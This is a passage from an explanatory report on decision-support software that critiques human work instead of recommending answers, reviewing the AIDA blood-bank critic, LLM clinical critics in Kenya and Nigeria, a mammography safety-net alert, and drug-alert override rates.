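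Abstention led people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance to accept more of the advice they did receive, while other people tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to mental effort, because confident people have to reconcile each recommendation with their own opinion, and fewer recommendations make that less tiring. Among people who considered themselves knowledgeable, acceptance also fell over repeated decisions, and abstention reduced the decline.

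The advice in this experiment was always appropriate, and the software withheld it at random. The design therefore isolates how people react when advice is withheld, but it cannot show whether withholding advice protects them from bad recommendations. If confident users accept more of the recommendations the software does make, they will also accept more of the mistakes that get past its filter. Abstention reduces commission errors only if the software is good at identifying its own doubtful cases. It would not have stopped the program that proposed the eastern route between two storms, because that program would not have classed the case as doubtful.

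Cohen and colleagues made a related calculation after their visual-puzzle experiment. They took the AI's answer whenever its leading option was far enough ahead of the next one, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. This rule would have produced 69.5% accuracy, against 60.5% for the same participants deciding for themselves, though no group of people worked under it. It would have recovered from 31.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for the participants, because the AI assigned high probabilities to some wrong answers.

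### How often the aid errs, and whether anyone notices

Across these tasks, both pilots in simulators and lay people solving puzzles generally do better with a correct recommendation than with no aid, but they often fail to correct a wrong one. The evidence that a wrong recommendation does more harm than a wrong description is narrower and comes mainly from the icing experiment.

As in flight planning, the balance of harm and help depends first on the aid's error rate. If an aid is right in a share p of cases, then

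overall accuracy = p × (share followed when right) + (1 − p) × (share recovered when wrong).

With the rates from the visual puzzles, people who see probabilities do better than people who read the language model's explanations if the AI is right less than about 72% of the time, and worse if it is right more often. This assumes that people would behave the same way with a more accurate AI, which is doubtful, and the difference between the two versions may be chance. Still, the calculation shows how the ranking of two designs can reverse when only the software's reliability changes.

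Overall accuracy is also a poor guide when one kind of error is much worse than the other. Suppose an aid judges 1,000 cases and gets 40 wrong, and people respond to it at the same rates. They would reach the right answer in about 81% of cases with explanations and 74% with probabilities. But they would leave about 34 of the aid's 40 wrong answers uncorrected with explanations, compared with 25 with probabilities. An organisation that counted only correct decisions would therefore choose explanations.

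How visible errors are also matters, though these experiments provide less evidence about it. A pilot who follows a bad icing command feels the aircraft respond, yet bad commands still hurt performance badly, especially in unfamiliar conditions. In the word task, people who saw recommendations, with or without explanations, required less evidence after the ten practice rounds than during them, even though feedback in those rounds had given them a chance to see the AI make mistakes. Staff who nominate a target may wait weeks to learn that a building was a shop, or never learn it, and have even less reason to tighten their standard.

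## Specifying what a critic checks and when it speaks

None of the pilots, dispatchers or puzzle-solvers in those experiments worked with a critic. Researchers had been building critics since the early 1980s, first for medicine and then for engineering and design. In the 1990s Philip Smith, one of the flight-planning researchers, and colleagues at Ohio State University tested one with blood-bank staff. A critic's designer has to decide how it finds faults, when it displays an alert, and whether the alert includes a replacement. A careless choice on any of these can bring back the problems of a recommending aid.

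### Comparing answers or testing them against rules

A comparing critic works out its own answer and reports where the person's answer differs. A rule-testing critic checks the person's answer against a set of requirements without producing its own. Irandoust calls these approaches differential and analytical critiquing.

Suppose an analyst nominates a building as a weapons cache. A comparing critic runs its own classifier on the images, gets "workshop" and reports the disagreement. A rule-testing critic checks, without classifying the building itself, that the latest report is recent enough, that the two supporting reports come from different informants, and that the coordinates match throughout the folder.

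Silverman and Wenig (1993), in *Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems*, describe software that first solves selected parts of the problem itself. A "difference analyser" then compares this solution with the user's, filters out differences too small to justify an interruption, and looks for an explanation that disturbs the user's solution as little as possible. Another component uses stored text to put the result into sentences.

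Every later step in a comparing critic depends on the software's own solution, so the critic is as brittle as a recommending aid that uses the same knowledge. In Case 3, the flight-planning program, used as a comparing critic, would have alerted pilots who sketched the safer western route but not those who sketched the poor eastern one. A rule that warned of routes close to a developing storm would have alerted only the pilots who sketched the eastern route.

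Comparison also works badly where several answers are acceptable. Irandoust takes this point from Jason Robbins, who worked on critics for software design. A critic that reports every departure from its preferred answer discourages good alternatives, and it cannot explain what is wrong with the user's answer if the two rest on different approaches. In Case 4, where the pilots split between a northern and a southern route for defensible reasons, a comparing critic would have faulted everyone on one side. Setting a threshold so that the critic ignores small differences helps only if the designers can measure how much worse one answer is than another.

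Still, comparison can expose a mistake that nobody thought to write a rule about, if the software's answer is right.

A rule-testing critic can start with very little knowledge. HYDRA, a critic for kitchen design, had only 24 rules, and according to Irandoust its general comments helped both amateur and professional designers. Each rule works independently, so adding or changing one doesn't disturb the others. But the rules can have exceptions that their authors overlooked.

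The value of partial knowledge depends on the work. Irandoust concludes that critics suit fields in which people solve problems by satisfying constraints, such as kitchen design, and that partial knowledge helps less in medical diagnosis. A simulation by Kuilboer and colleagues, which Irandoust reports, had more favourable results. Human reviewers commented on general practitioners' decisions using the information in the records. Over 87 visits they made 90 requests for further information, and the doctors met 64% of them. The reviewers then left 74% of their comments unchanged, altered 26% and added 15 new ones.

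Incomplete records were therefore still enough for most of the comments. But the reviewers were people, who can fill gaps from experience, unlike a list of rules. A change to one comment in four would also matter a great deal if the decision were a strike.

Target nomination involves both kinds of work. Checking dates, coordinates and the no-strike list is a matter of constraints, while judging what a building is used for is closer to diagnosis. For that judgement, a rule-testing critic can more easily check how the analyst reached it than whether it is true. Rhein-Desel and Puppe, also in Irandoust's survey, planned a medical critic that combined the approaches. It would compare the user's answer with that of a standard diagnostic program and separately check it against a library of obvious mistakes.

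### Deciding which errors to look for

ATTENDING, Perry Miller's anaesthesia critic, is of the comparing kind. Irandoust credits Miller with first using the word "critic" for such software, in 1986, though Silverman and Wenig cite his work from 1983. They also cite a 1983 paper by Langlotz and Shortliffe on ONCOCIN, a clinical consultation system that explained how a doctor's plan differed from its own.

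Miller found that he had to choose a constrained field, and moved from anaesthesia in general to the treatment of high blood pressure. He thought critics most useful where a practitioner has to keep many procedures, risks, side effects and costs in mind. He also set out when a critic can simply look up its response to a mistake:

- The designers can write a rule for each type of wrong answer.
- The rules for judging an answer are few and objective.
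- The task has only one or two correct outcomes.
- The critic can judge each part of the task separately.

When a task has many workable answers and the standards are partly subjective, the critic has to compare the risks and benefits of the alternatives. When the parts of a plan depend on one another, it has to evaluate the plan as a whole. According to Irandoust, neither Miller nor anyone else had yet attempted this. Critics that use language models may be able to do it, because they can process a whole record at once.

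Gerhard Fischer and his colleagues, who built JANUS and HYDRA, worked on design, where the problem changes as the designer works, so they divided the rules into three kinds. Generic rules express accepted practice for any kitchen. Specific rules apply only when the designer has stated a certain requirement, and interpretive rules represent one school of design or area of expertise. A related system recommends placing the dishwasher to the right of the sink unless the cook is left-handed. Applying a rule like that requires information about the user's goals. In JANUS the designer enters them on a form, while TraumaTIQ, a critic for treating severe injuries, infers them from the doctor's actions. Inference saves typing, but the software can infer the wrong goals.

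Silverman and Wenig start instead from the errors that competent people make. They list the facts and steps a task requires, then watch experts do the task while thinking aloud and note which items they neglect. An expert may know an item but overlook it, or may never have learned it, and the two cases call for different alerts. A doctor who forgot to check kidney function needs only a reminder, but one who doesn't know that the kidneys matter needs an explanation on the spot.

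The list can include checks on the quality of the user's knowledge as well as on the steps. In a scheme of Silverman's that Irandoust reproduces, a critic can test whether that knowledge is clear, is coherent, leads to something workable, and corresponds to reality. A nomination with two dates for the same sighting is incoherent, and software can detect that from the text. A nomination that lists a shop as a weapons cache may pass every test except correspondence to reality.

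### Choosing when the alert appears

A passive critic checks the user's work only when asked, while an active critic checks it without a request, either during the work or at the end. The spelling checkers Silverman and Wenig describe are passive and process the finished document, whereas the expert critics they recommend interrupt when they find a serious error. Irandoust associates more interference with rule testing than with comparison, because a rule-testing critic can check the work throughout the task. But the same rule can run once at the end, so designers can choose the timing separately from the checking method.

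| When the critic checks | What it is well placed to catch | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| After each action | A slip, while the person still remembers making it | Broken concentration, and alerts about steps the person was about to correct |
| At each intermediate conclusion | A wrong conclusion, before others depend on it | The person must record conclusions in a form the software can read |
| When the person submits the solution | Missing parts, and contradictions between parts | Rework, if later conclusions depend on the faulty one |

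The evidence on timing is thin but fairly consistent. In one study that recorded designers' reasoning as they worked, the designers often called on passive critics only after a poor solution had become hard to repair. Fischer's group found that active critics could interrupt professional designers at the wrong time, especially when the alert concerned a different level of detail from the one the designer had in mind. Based on its work on a critic for window layouts, the group advised intervening when a choice may be poor and later choices are likely to depend on it.

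The timing of a critic's check matters when later conclusions depend on earlier ones. In an invented example, an analyst nominating a target concludes that a truck park belongs to a certain brigade, then that the shed beside it is the brigade's fuel store, and then that destroying the shed would stop the brigade from moving. The first conclusion is wrong because a report confused two units. If the critic checks the unit's identity when the analyst records it, the analyst loses a few minutes. If the critic waits for the finished nomination, the analyst has to discard the whole argument and may by then be inclined to defend it.

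Some faults, such as a missing required element, can be detected only once the analyst regards the nomination as complete. A specification should therefore schedule each check for the earliest point when the necessary information exists, and repeat any check whose result can change.

It is harder to time a critic's comments when work is continuous. Silverman pointed out that operators in command and control, who direct forces and monitor events in real time, never announce that they have finished one problem and are starting the next, so the critic has to infer it. Deliberate targeting avoids this difficulty because staff submit a folder or a list at known points, but dynamic targeting often does not.

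TraumaTIQ shows that a critic can at least follow fast-moving work. The thesis *Critiquing* (1996) describes how the software evaluates a doctor's plan while an injured patient is being treated, and tries to intervene before a problem occurs, even when it has only partial information. In the evaluation, the software's assessments of plans significantly predicted the overall ratings that judges gave the same cases. This suggests the software can recognise poor plans, but a trauma team must also be able to read its alerts and use them while treating a patient.

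### Naming the fault or supplying a replacement

Some critics also suggest an alternative. For example, software for planning the San Francisco Water Department's operations commented on the operator's plan and offered its own plans beside it. Its developers thought this was useful when several approaches are valid and the choice is partly subjective.

A critic that supplies a replacement answer saves time, but it turns that step back into a recommendation, and a person who accepts a wrong replacement makes a commission error. Having a first answer gave people some protection in the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues. But the person usually sees the replacement just after an alert has given them a reason to doubt their first answer, when their resistance is probably lowest. A hurried user could also learn to enter any answer and wait for the correction, which would make the critic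 a recommending aid with an extra step.

How the critic finds fault limits this choice. A comparing critic already has a replacement, and telling the person only that the answers differ would be of little use. A rule-testing critic can name the requirement that the person's answer breaks, but it often has no better answer to offer. Robbins describes such critics as guiding users "away from recognized problems rather than guiding them to known solutions".

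A designer can also have the alert show the evidence behind it. For a building nominated as a weapons cache, the alert might show that a pharmacy is registered at the same address, without proposing a new label. The analyst can then investigate, and can notice an error in the register more easily than if the software gave only a finished answer. If the designers do want the software to propose an alternative, it should run every check on that alternative that it ran on the person's solution.

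### The blood-bank critic and the errors it monitored

Before a transfusion, a blood bank has to find out whether the patient has antibodies that would attack the donor's red cells. People can acquire these antibodies from an earlier transfusion or pregnancy. A technologist mixes the patient's plasma with a panel of test cells, each carrying a known set of antigens (the markers that antibodies recognise), and sees which cells react. If a cell carries an antigen but does not react, the patient probably has no antibody against it, so the technologist rules that antibody out.

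A real panel has many more cells and antigens than this invented one:

| Test cell | Antigens on the cell | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E and K | Reaction |
| 2 | K | No reaction |
| 3 | E | Reaction |

Cell 2 rules out an antibody against K (anti-K), and both cells that carry E reacted, so anti-E explains the results. But no cell carries C, so the patient could have anti-C as well. A technologist who reports anti-E alone may send the patient blood that causes a reaction.

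Strohm, Smith and colleagues (1991) sorted the errors that technologists make in this work by probable cause. Sixteen were clerical errors or slips, meaning minor mistakes and lapses of memory. Their proposed remedies included computer aids to detect faulty rule-outs and missing test results, careful review before transfusion, and a better panel layout.

This work led to the Antibody Identification Assistant (AIDA). The table lists its five checks as Irandoust describes them, with examples from the invented panel.

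| What AIDA checked | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Wrong steps | Ruling out anti-E from cell 3, which reacted |
| Missed steps | Not ruling out anti-K, although cell 2 allows it |
| Incomplete procedure | Reporting an answer before excluding anti-C |
| Fit between answer and data | Reporting anti-K alone, which leaves the reaction of cell 3 unexplained |
| Plausibility, given how common each antibody is | Reporting anti-E alone in an Rh-negative patient, which is very rare |

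Irandoust calls the first two "errors of commission" and "errors of omission", but here the terms refer to the technologist's own mistakes, not to mistakes that come from following or trusting the software.

The software can run all five checks without identifying the patient's antibody. The first two can run while the technologist works, and the last two only when there is an answer to examine. The software can check only the steps it has a record of. Technologists working on paper cross antibodies off a sheet, and when they make the same marks on a screen, a program can test each one as an intermediate conclusion.

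### Misdiagnosis with and without the critic

Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, compared two groups of medical technologists on four cases, one with the critic and one with no decision support. Misdiagnosis was significantly lower overall with the critic (p < 0.000005). According to the group's 1999 account, it disappeared in three of the cases and fell by 31% in the fourth, which the researchers had chosen because it lay beyond the software's competence.

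The fourth case matters most for the argument about brittleness, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Guerlain and colleagues call the improvement there a "trend", which usually means the difference was not statistically significant. The very small probability is for all four cases together, including three that the critic could handle.

A large difference between small groups can still be uncertain. Suppose, as an invented example, that each group had 16 technologists, and that eight misdiagnosed the hard case without the critic and three with it. The misdiagnosis rate would fall from 50% to 19%, a drop of 31 percentage points, but Fisher's exact test would give a two-sided p-value of about 0.14. If "31%" instead means a relative fall, the rate would drop only from 50% to about 35%, and the evidence would be weaker.

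Even so, the direction of the result is encouraging, because wrong advice from a brittle recommending aid tends to make people perform worse than they would alone. Guerlain and colleagues attribute the difference to the division of labour. Technologists who do the analysis themselves get feedback on a step they have just taken, so they have a basis for judging whether the computer's reasoning applies. Some of AIDA's checks may also have remained valid in the hard case even though others did not.

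### The same knowledge as an automated assistant

Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (2020) compared two uses of the software in an earlier pilot study with 32 certified technologists, reported in *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*. (The journal put the paper online in 2020, but the study dates from the 1990s.) In one design, the computer completed subtasks when the technologist asked it to. In the other, the technologist did the whole analysis while the computer monitored it and displayed critiques. Technologists with the automated subtasks made 29% more errors than those who received critiques.

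In Irandoust's account of the research, the two designs showed no statistical difference in wrong final answers where the computer's knowledge was adequate. The 29% increase came from a case in which its knowledge was brittle. If so, the critic's advantage depends on how often such cases occur. With invented case numbers, if 40 of 1,000 cases were brittle and the figure meant 29 percentage points, automation would lead to about 12 more misdiagnoses.

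The paper's claim that automation "induced" the additional errors goes a little beyond what the study's design can support. The study compared two roles for the computer and had no unaided group, so the difference in errors could have arisen because automation led technologists into errors, because critiquing caught errors they would have made anyway, or both. The experiment with four cases supports the second explanation, since the critic reduced errors compared with no aid. The flight-planning experiment makes the first plausible too.

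### How far the blood-bank result reaches

AIDA's main result shows that a good critic can be much better than no aid. It does not show whether critics are better than recommending aids. The pilot study addresses that question only in part, because its software completed subtasks on request rather than displaying a whole answer. The same research group designed the critic and ran the tests, so the result may partly reflect their skill in choosing the checks.

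Antibody identification suits a critic unusually well because the list of possible antibodies is known, the procedure is standard, and most of the evidence is on one panel that both the technologist and the software can read. Staff who nominate a building have no complete list of what it might be, and the decisive fact may be in another agency's files or not be recorded at all. The counterpart to AIDA's check for unexplained reactions is to ask whether the proposed function accounts for everything observed at the site, but someone first has to describe the observations in a form that software can compare. A plausibility check would be harder to transfer, because blood banks know roughly how common each antibody is and nobody has comparable figures for weapons caches.

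AIDA's users also knew the task. They were certified technologists, and Silverman and Wenig recommend critics for people who can already produce their own solutions. For students, the Ohio State group developed a separate program, the Transfusion Medicine Tutor. According to Miller, Smith and colleagues in *The use of computers in teaching clinical laboratory science*, it detects errors as students solve actual cases, coaches those who have difficulty and suggests more advanced methods. Obradovich (1996), in *The Transfusion Medicine Tutor*, tested the program in two studies, the first with 30 students. A tutor and a critic may run similar checks, but a beginner needs to learn the reasoning, while an expert may need only a short reminder. A critic that was sufficient for AIDA's users could alert a newly assigned targeting officer to a problem the officer doesn't know how to resolve.

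AIDA's designers also started with a catalogue of real mistakes, which they used to decide what to check. A critic for nominations would need a similar study of past nominations that proved wrong. Vetting and validation records would include the flaws that reviewers caught but not the ones they missed, which are the most important for a new critic to find.

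## Learning from language-model critics in working clinics

AIDA, the blood-bank critic, could check only for mistakes its designers had written rules for. A large language model can comment on ordinary clinical notes without a separate rule for each mistake. Clinics in Kenya and Nigeria have tested critics built on such models. A German screening programme has tested a critic for breast X-rays, built on image-recognition software, that displays far fewer alerts.

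### How AI Consult checks a visit

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of medical training see most patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's critic, AI Consult, which sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o. An earlier Penda system based on fixed rules, together with other quality work, raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, but it covered only some common conditions.

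An officer types notes into the electronic record during the visit. When the officer leaves one of the key fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines), the software sends everything written so far to the model. Instructions sent with the notes describe Penda's clinics, summarise local guidelines and give examples of green, yellow and red responses. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, yellow as a bell that the officer may open or ignore, and red as a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can then change the entry, which triggers a new check, or override the alert.

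OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes an officer who had diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. The copilot's alert noted that the diagnosis did not address the anaemia, named iron deficiency and chronic disease as possible causes, and suggested further tests. The officer added iron-deficiency anaemia to the record but did not change the list of tests. The alert exposed an oversight, but it also worked as a recommendation, because the officer adopted one of the causes it named without testing for it.

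### What Penda changed before clinicians heeded it

The first version, introduced in February 2024, was a passive critic. Officers had to click a button to get comments, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda's own reviewers rated none of 100 sampled responses as unsafe, but they found many cases in which officers ignored correct advice.

The second version ran in the background, and Penda had to work out when it should call the model. Penda first tried calling it when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back, so Penda moved the check to the moment the officer leaves a field. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger a check on the next, unfinished section and produce another red alert, so engineers removed that trigger.

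Penda also relaxed the threshold for red alerts about gaps in the patient's history because they appeared so often, but missing vital signs stayed red. An early design showed nothing when the model found no problem, so officers waited in case an alert was still coming. Penda added the green tick to show that the check had finished. Responses slowed when many officers began using the system at once, so engineers rewrote the code to bring the average response time below three seconds.

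At first, the alerts had little effect. Penda tracked the share of visits in which the last response in any category was still red. For officers without the tool, the software ran silently and logged the alerts it would have displayed, which gave Penda a baseline. At the start, 35–40% of visits ended in red in both groups. Penda then coached officers to write notes during the visit, chose respected colleagues to explain the tool, and sent officers their own figures with their rank among peers. The share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Penda made these changes together, so it is unclear which mattered most.

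### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although their groups of 20,589 and 18,990 add up to 39,579. OpenAI's account gives the first group as 20,859, so 20,589 is probably a typo. The difference does not affect the results, which come from a random sample of 5,666 visits. Physicians who did not know which officers had the tool read the notes and rated four aspects of each visit.

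| Aspect of the visit | Relative reduction in errors with AI Consult | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

These figures cover the seven weeks after the coaching began. In the month before, the reductions were about 6% for diagnosis and 4% for treatment, and neither was statistically significant.

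Treatment errors remained common even with the tool. Korom and colleagues calculate that it prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. Combined with the 13% reduction, this implies that reviewers found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. A green response was also weak evidence that a visit was free of errors. Reviewers found a treatment error in 68% of visits that ended in red and 34% of those that ended in green. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour. An officer who took the green tick as approval would therefore have made many omission errors.

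Two physicians who read the same notes often disagreed about whether the notes contained an error, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.22 to 0.29 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement of this kind usually hides a real difference rather than creating a false one. A more serious concern is that officers with the tool wrote longer notes, which reviewers may have rated more highly even when the care was the same.

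OpenAI funded the study, employed several of its authors and selected the reviewing physicians. Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Penda reached only about 40% of patients for this follow-up.

Penda's safety reports include a death in each group after the software had raised red alerts. One patient, a young adult with chest pain, saw an officer without the tool, so the alerts were only logged. The other, an infant with low oxygen, saw an officer who had the tool. The alerts recommended giving oxygen and checking the infant's breathing, but this was early in the rollout, when red alerts did not display reliably, and Penda could not determine whether the officer saw them.

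### What the randomized trial could detect

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomized trial of the tool. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it, enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed 9,347. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. Treatment failure meant that within 14 days a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Family physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

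Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes effects from 45% lower odds to 8% higher odds.

The raw percentages and the adjusted ratio point in opposite directions because the adjustment compares officers within the same clinic, and the two groups saw different numbers of patients at each clinic. At one clinic the tool group saw 90 patients and the other group saw 585, while at another the tool group saw 1,088 and the other group saw 401.

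An invented example shows how this can reverse a result. Suppose treatment fails for 1% of patients at clinic A and 4% at clinic B, and the tool cuts both rates by a fifth. Officers with the tool see 1,000 patients at A and 3,000 at B, and officers without it see 3,000 at A and 1,000 at B. The tool group has 104 failures and the other group has 70, even though the tool helped at both clinics.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The decrease was in the adjusted odds of failure, but the actual count of failures was higher with the tool.

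The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which is a very large effect for software that only comments on notes. If the true reduction was 23%, a trial of this size would reach statistical significance only a little over a quarter of the time, using the researchers' allowance for similarity among one officer's patients. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 40,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000. The paper gives a similar figure of more than 100,000, but for rarer events such as hospitalisation and death. The trial therefore makes a halving of failures unlikely but provides little evidence about smaller benefits.

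The timing may also have hidden some of the effect. The trial began four days after the earlier rollout ended, in the same network. If any officers in the control group had already used the tool, they may have kept habits they learned from it.

Expert reviewers again preferred the records made with the tool. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool for diagnosis, completeness of notes and treatment plan, and all three intervals were well above 1. But the groups did not differ clearly on three specific measures of care: correct antibiotic use for fever, diagnosis of high blood pressure, and care of malnourished children.

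The experts also reviewed 1,000 responses that came with red alerts. They rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officer's response to the advice justified in only 284 cases, although, unlike the officer, they had not seen the patient.

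### One set of plans, three kinds of evidence

Reviewers who read only notes cannot find facts that the clinician missed or left out. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, addressed this problem at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients and drafted a plan for each. A language model commented on the draft, and the worker could revise it. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the worker's plan without being told which was which. The study also offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.

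Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%. After 95% of visits they said the comments had helped them provide better care. The other evidence was less favourable.

| Evidence | Problem measured | Before comments | Change after comments (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site physicians, 450 patients | Plan contains an error | 64% | −0.9 points (−4 to +2) |
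| On-site physicians, 59 selected patients | Plan contains an error | 93% | −3.6 points (−13 to +6) |
| Academic physicians reading notes, same 59 patients | Plan contains an error | 63% | −15.8 points (−24 to −7) |
| Laboratory tests for three conditions | Treatment does not fit the result | 7.4% | −0.4 points (−1.2 to +0.4) |

The intervals are approximate and come from the published standard errors. The first row excludes early patients because a software error always showed physicians the unrevised plan first.

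The academic reviewers saw a large improvement, but the physicians who had met the patients saw almost none. Abaluck and colleagues chose those 59 patients because the on-site physicians had rated the first plan as very harmful or had seen a large change between versions, so the figures do not describe ordinary patients. The gap between the two groups is about 12 points, with a standard error of about 6.5 if their ratings are independent, so it could be due to chance.

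Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the comments led to more treatment. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the on-site physicians may have known from talking to the patients that the extra treatment was unlikely to work.

The laboratory results are harder to dispute. After reading the comments, workers ordered 27 additional anaemia tests and 15 additional urine tests, and each set of extra tests included one positive. They also dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative. One worker received sound advice from the model to confirm malaria with a test before treating it, but deleted the test and kept the drug, which made the plan worse.

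Abaluck and colleagues also measured how well health workers chose among the model's recommendations, which averaged about 3.8 per patient. They used another language model to compare the recommendations with the physician's plan, and found that 53% would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Workers followed about a third of all recommendations, and 58% of those they followed brought their plans closer to the physician's, so they chose only slightly better than chance. The physician's plan is also an imperfect standard, since physicians missed as many cases of anaemia as health workers did.

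### A critic that appears in under 1% of readings

In Germany's breast-screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, and a panel discusses any case that either finds suspicious. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied software that includes a critic called the safety net. The radiologist first reads the images without the safety net. If the radiologist judges them normal but the software rates them highly suspicious, an alert marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider. The study, known as PRAIM, ran from July 2021 to February 2023.

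| Step | Examinations |
|---|---|
| At least one radiologist used the software | 260,739 |
| Software rated the images highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had judged them normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for further tests | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

The alert appeared in 0.9% of examinations and led to one cancer diagnosis for every 11 alerts. Of the women recalled after an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with about 15% of those recalled in the group without the software. The researchers set the threshold high so that alerts would be rare, and biopsies gave a definite answer for suspicious findings.

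Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That may be too strong, since a second radiologist also read the images and might have caught some of the cancers. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected, and finding out will take two to three years of follow-up.

The study found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with no increase in recalls. This increase cannot all be attributed to the safety net, because the software also labelled more than half of the examinations as normal before the radiologist opened them, which is a recommendation. Radiologists also chose when to use the software, and some used it mainly for examinations labelled normal. The analysis adjusted for this statistically, but random assignment would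 have been more convincing.

### Why better decisions on paper may not help patients

Many errors do no lasting harm, because most patients in primary care recover anyway. At Penda, reviewers found treatment errors in about half of visits, yet treatment failed for only about 2% of patients. As an invented example, suppose treatment fails for 2.5% of patients when the officer makes an error and for 1.5% otherwise. Reducing the error rate from 57% to 49% would then lower failures from 207 to 199 per 10,000 patients. The trial had no realistic chance of detecting a real benefit that small.

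Reviewers' ratings may also reflect better documentation. AI Consult and the reviewers read the same notes, so an officer who fills a gap after an alert can raise the rating even if the patient's care doesn't change. Over the 2025 study, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool. They may have become better clinicians or learned which details the software checks for in a note.

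Patients' judgements are also an imperfect measure. Korom and colleagues found that patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere when the officer had prescribed inappropriate medicines (7.9%) than when all medicines were appropriate (12.3%), perhaps because people who leave with the medicines they wanted feel well treated.

Even a confirmed diagnosis may not lead to a better outcome. Of the 204 cancers found after safety-net alerts, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become invasive. Across the study, ductal carcinoma in situ accounted for 0.6 of the one additional cancer found per 1,000 women, while invasive cancers increased by 0.4 per 1,000, with an interval from −0.2 to 1.0. Some women may therefore have had treatment they did not need.

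An alert is more likely to help when it leads the clinician to collect new evidence. Vyonne Njeri, a Penda clinical officer, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She went back to him, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

In target nomination, the board that reviews a folder is in the same position as the academic physicians in Nigeria. If a critic prompts an analyst to add a date, a second report and a clearer explanation, the board will probably rate the folder more highly, even if the nominated building is a shop.

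## Setting how often a critic interrupts

A critic that prompts an analyst to look for new evidence helps only if the analyst reads its alerts. People who see too many poor alerts stop reading them, while people who rarely see any alerts may assume that a nomination without one is sound. Changing the alert threshold usually eases one problem and worsens the other. Most of the evidence on ignored alerts comes from hospitals, where software has checked drug orders for more than two decades. The evidence on people wrongly trusting the absence of an alert comes mainly from breast screening and simulated flying.

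### How often doctors override drug alerts

Hospital software checks drug orders against the patient's allergies, other medicines, age and kidney function, and alerts doctors to possible problems. Doctors have overridden a large share of these alerts for as long as researchers have measured the override rate. *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information* cites a 2006 review that found rates from 49% to 96%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found almost the same range, 46% to 96%, in 23 studies from before and after that review. At the hospital studied in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts.

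In many of the studies, pharmacists, doctors or nurses also judged whether the overrides were appropriate, using the patients' charts and written criteria. The table shows the lowest and highest results that Poly and colleagues report for each type of alert.

| What the alert concerned | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy to the drug | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction with another drug | 56–96% | 0–95% |
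| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| The patient's age | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

The 95% for drug interactions may be a mistake, since no study in the review's detailed results exceeds 84%. The ranges are wide partly because the hospitals ran different software and each research team wrote its own criteria. Reviewers within a study agreed closely (kappa 0.79 to 0.97), but they used the same criteria, so reviewers in different studies could still classify the same override differently.

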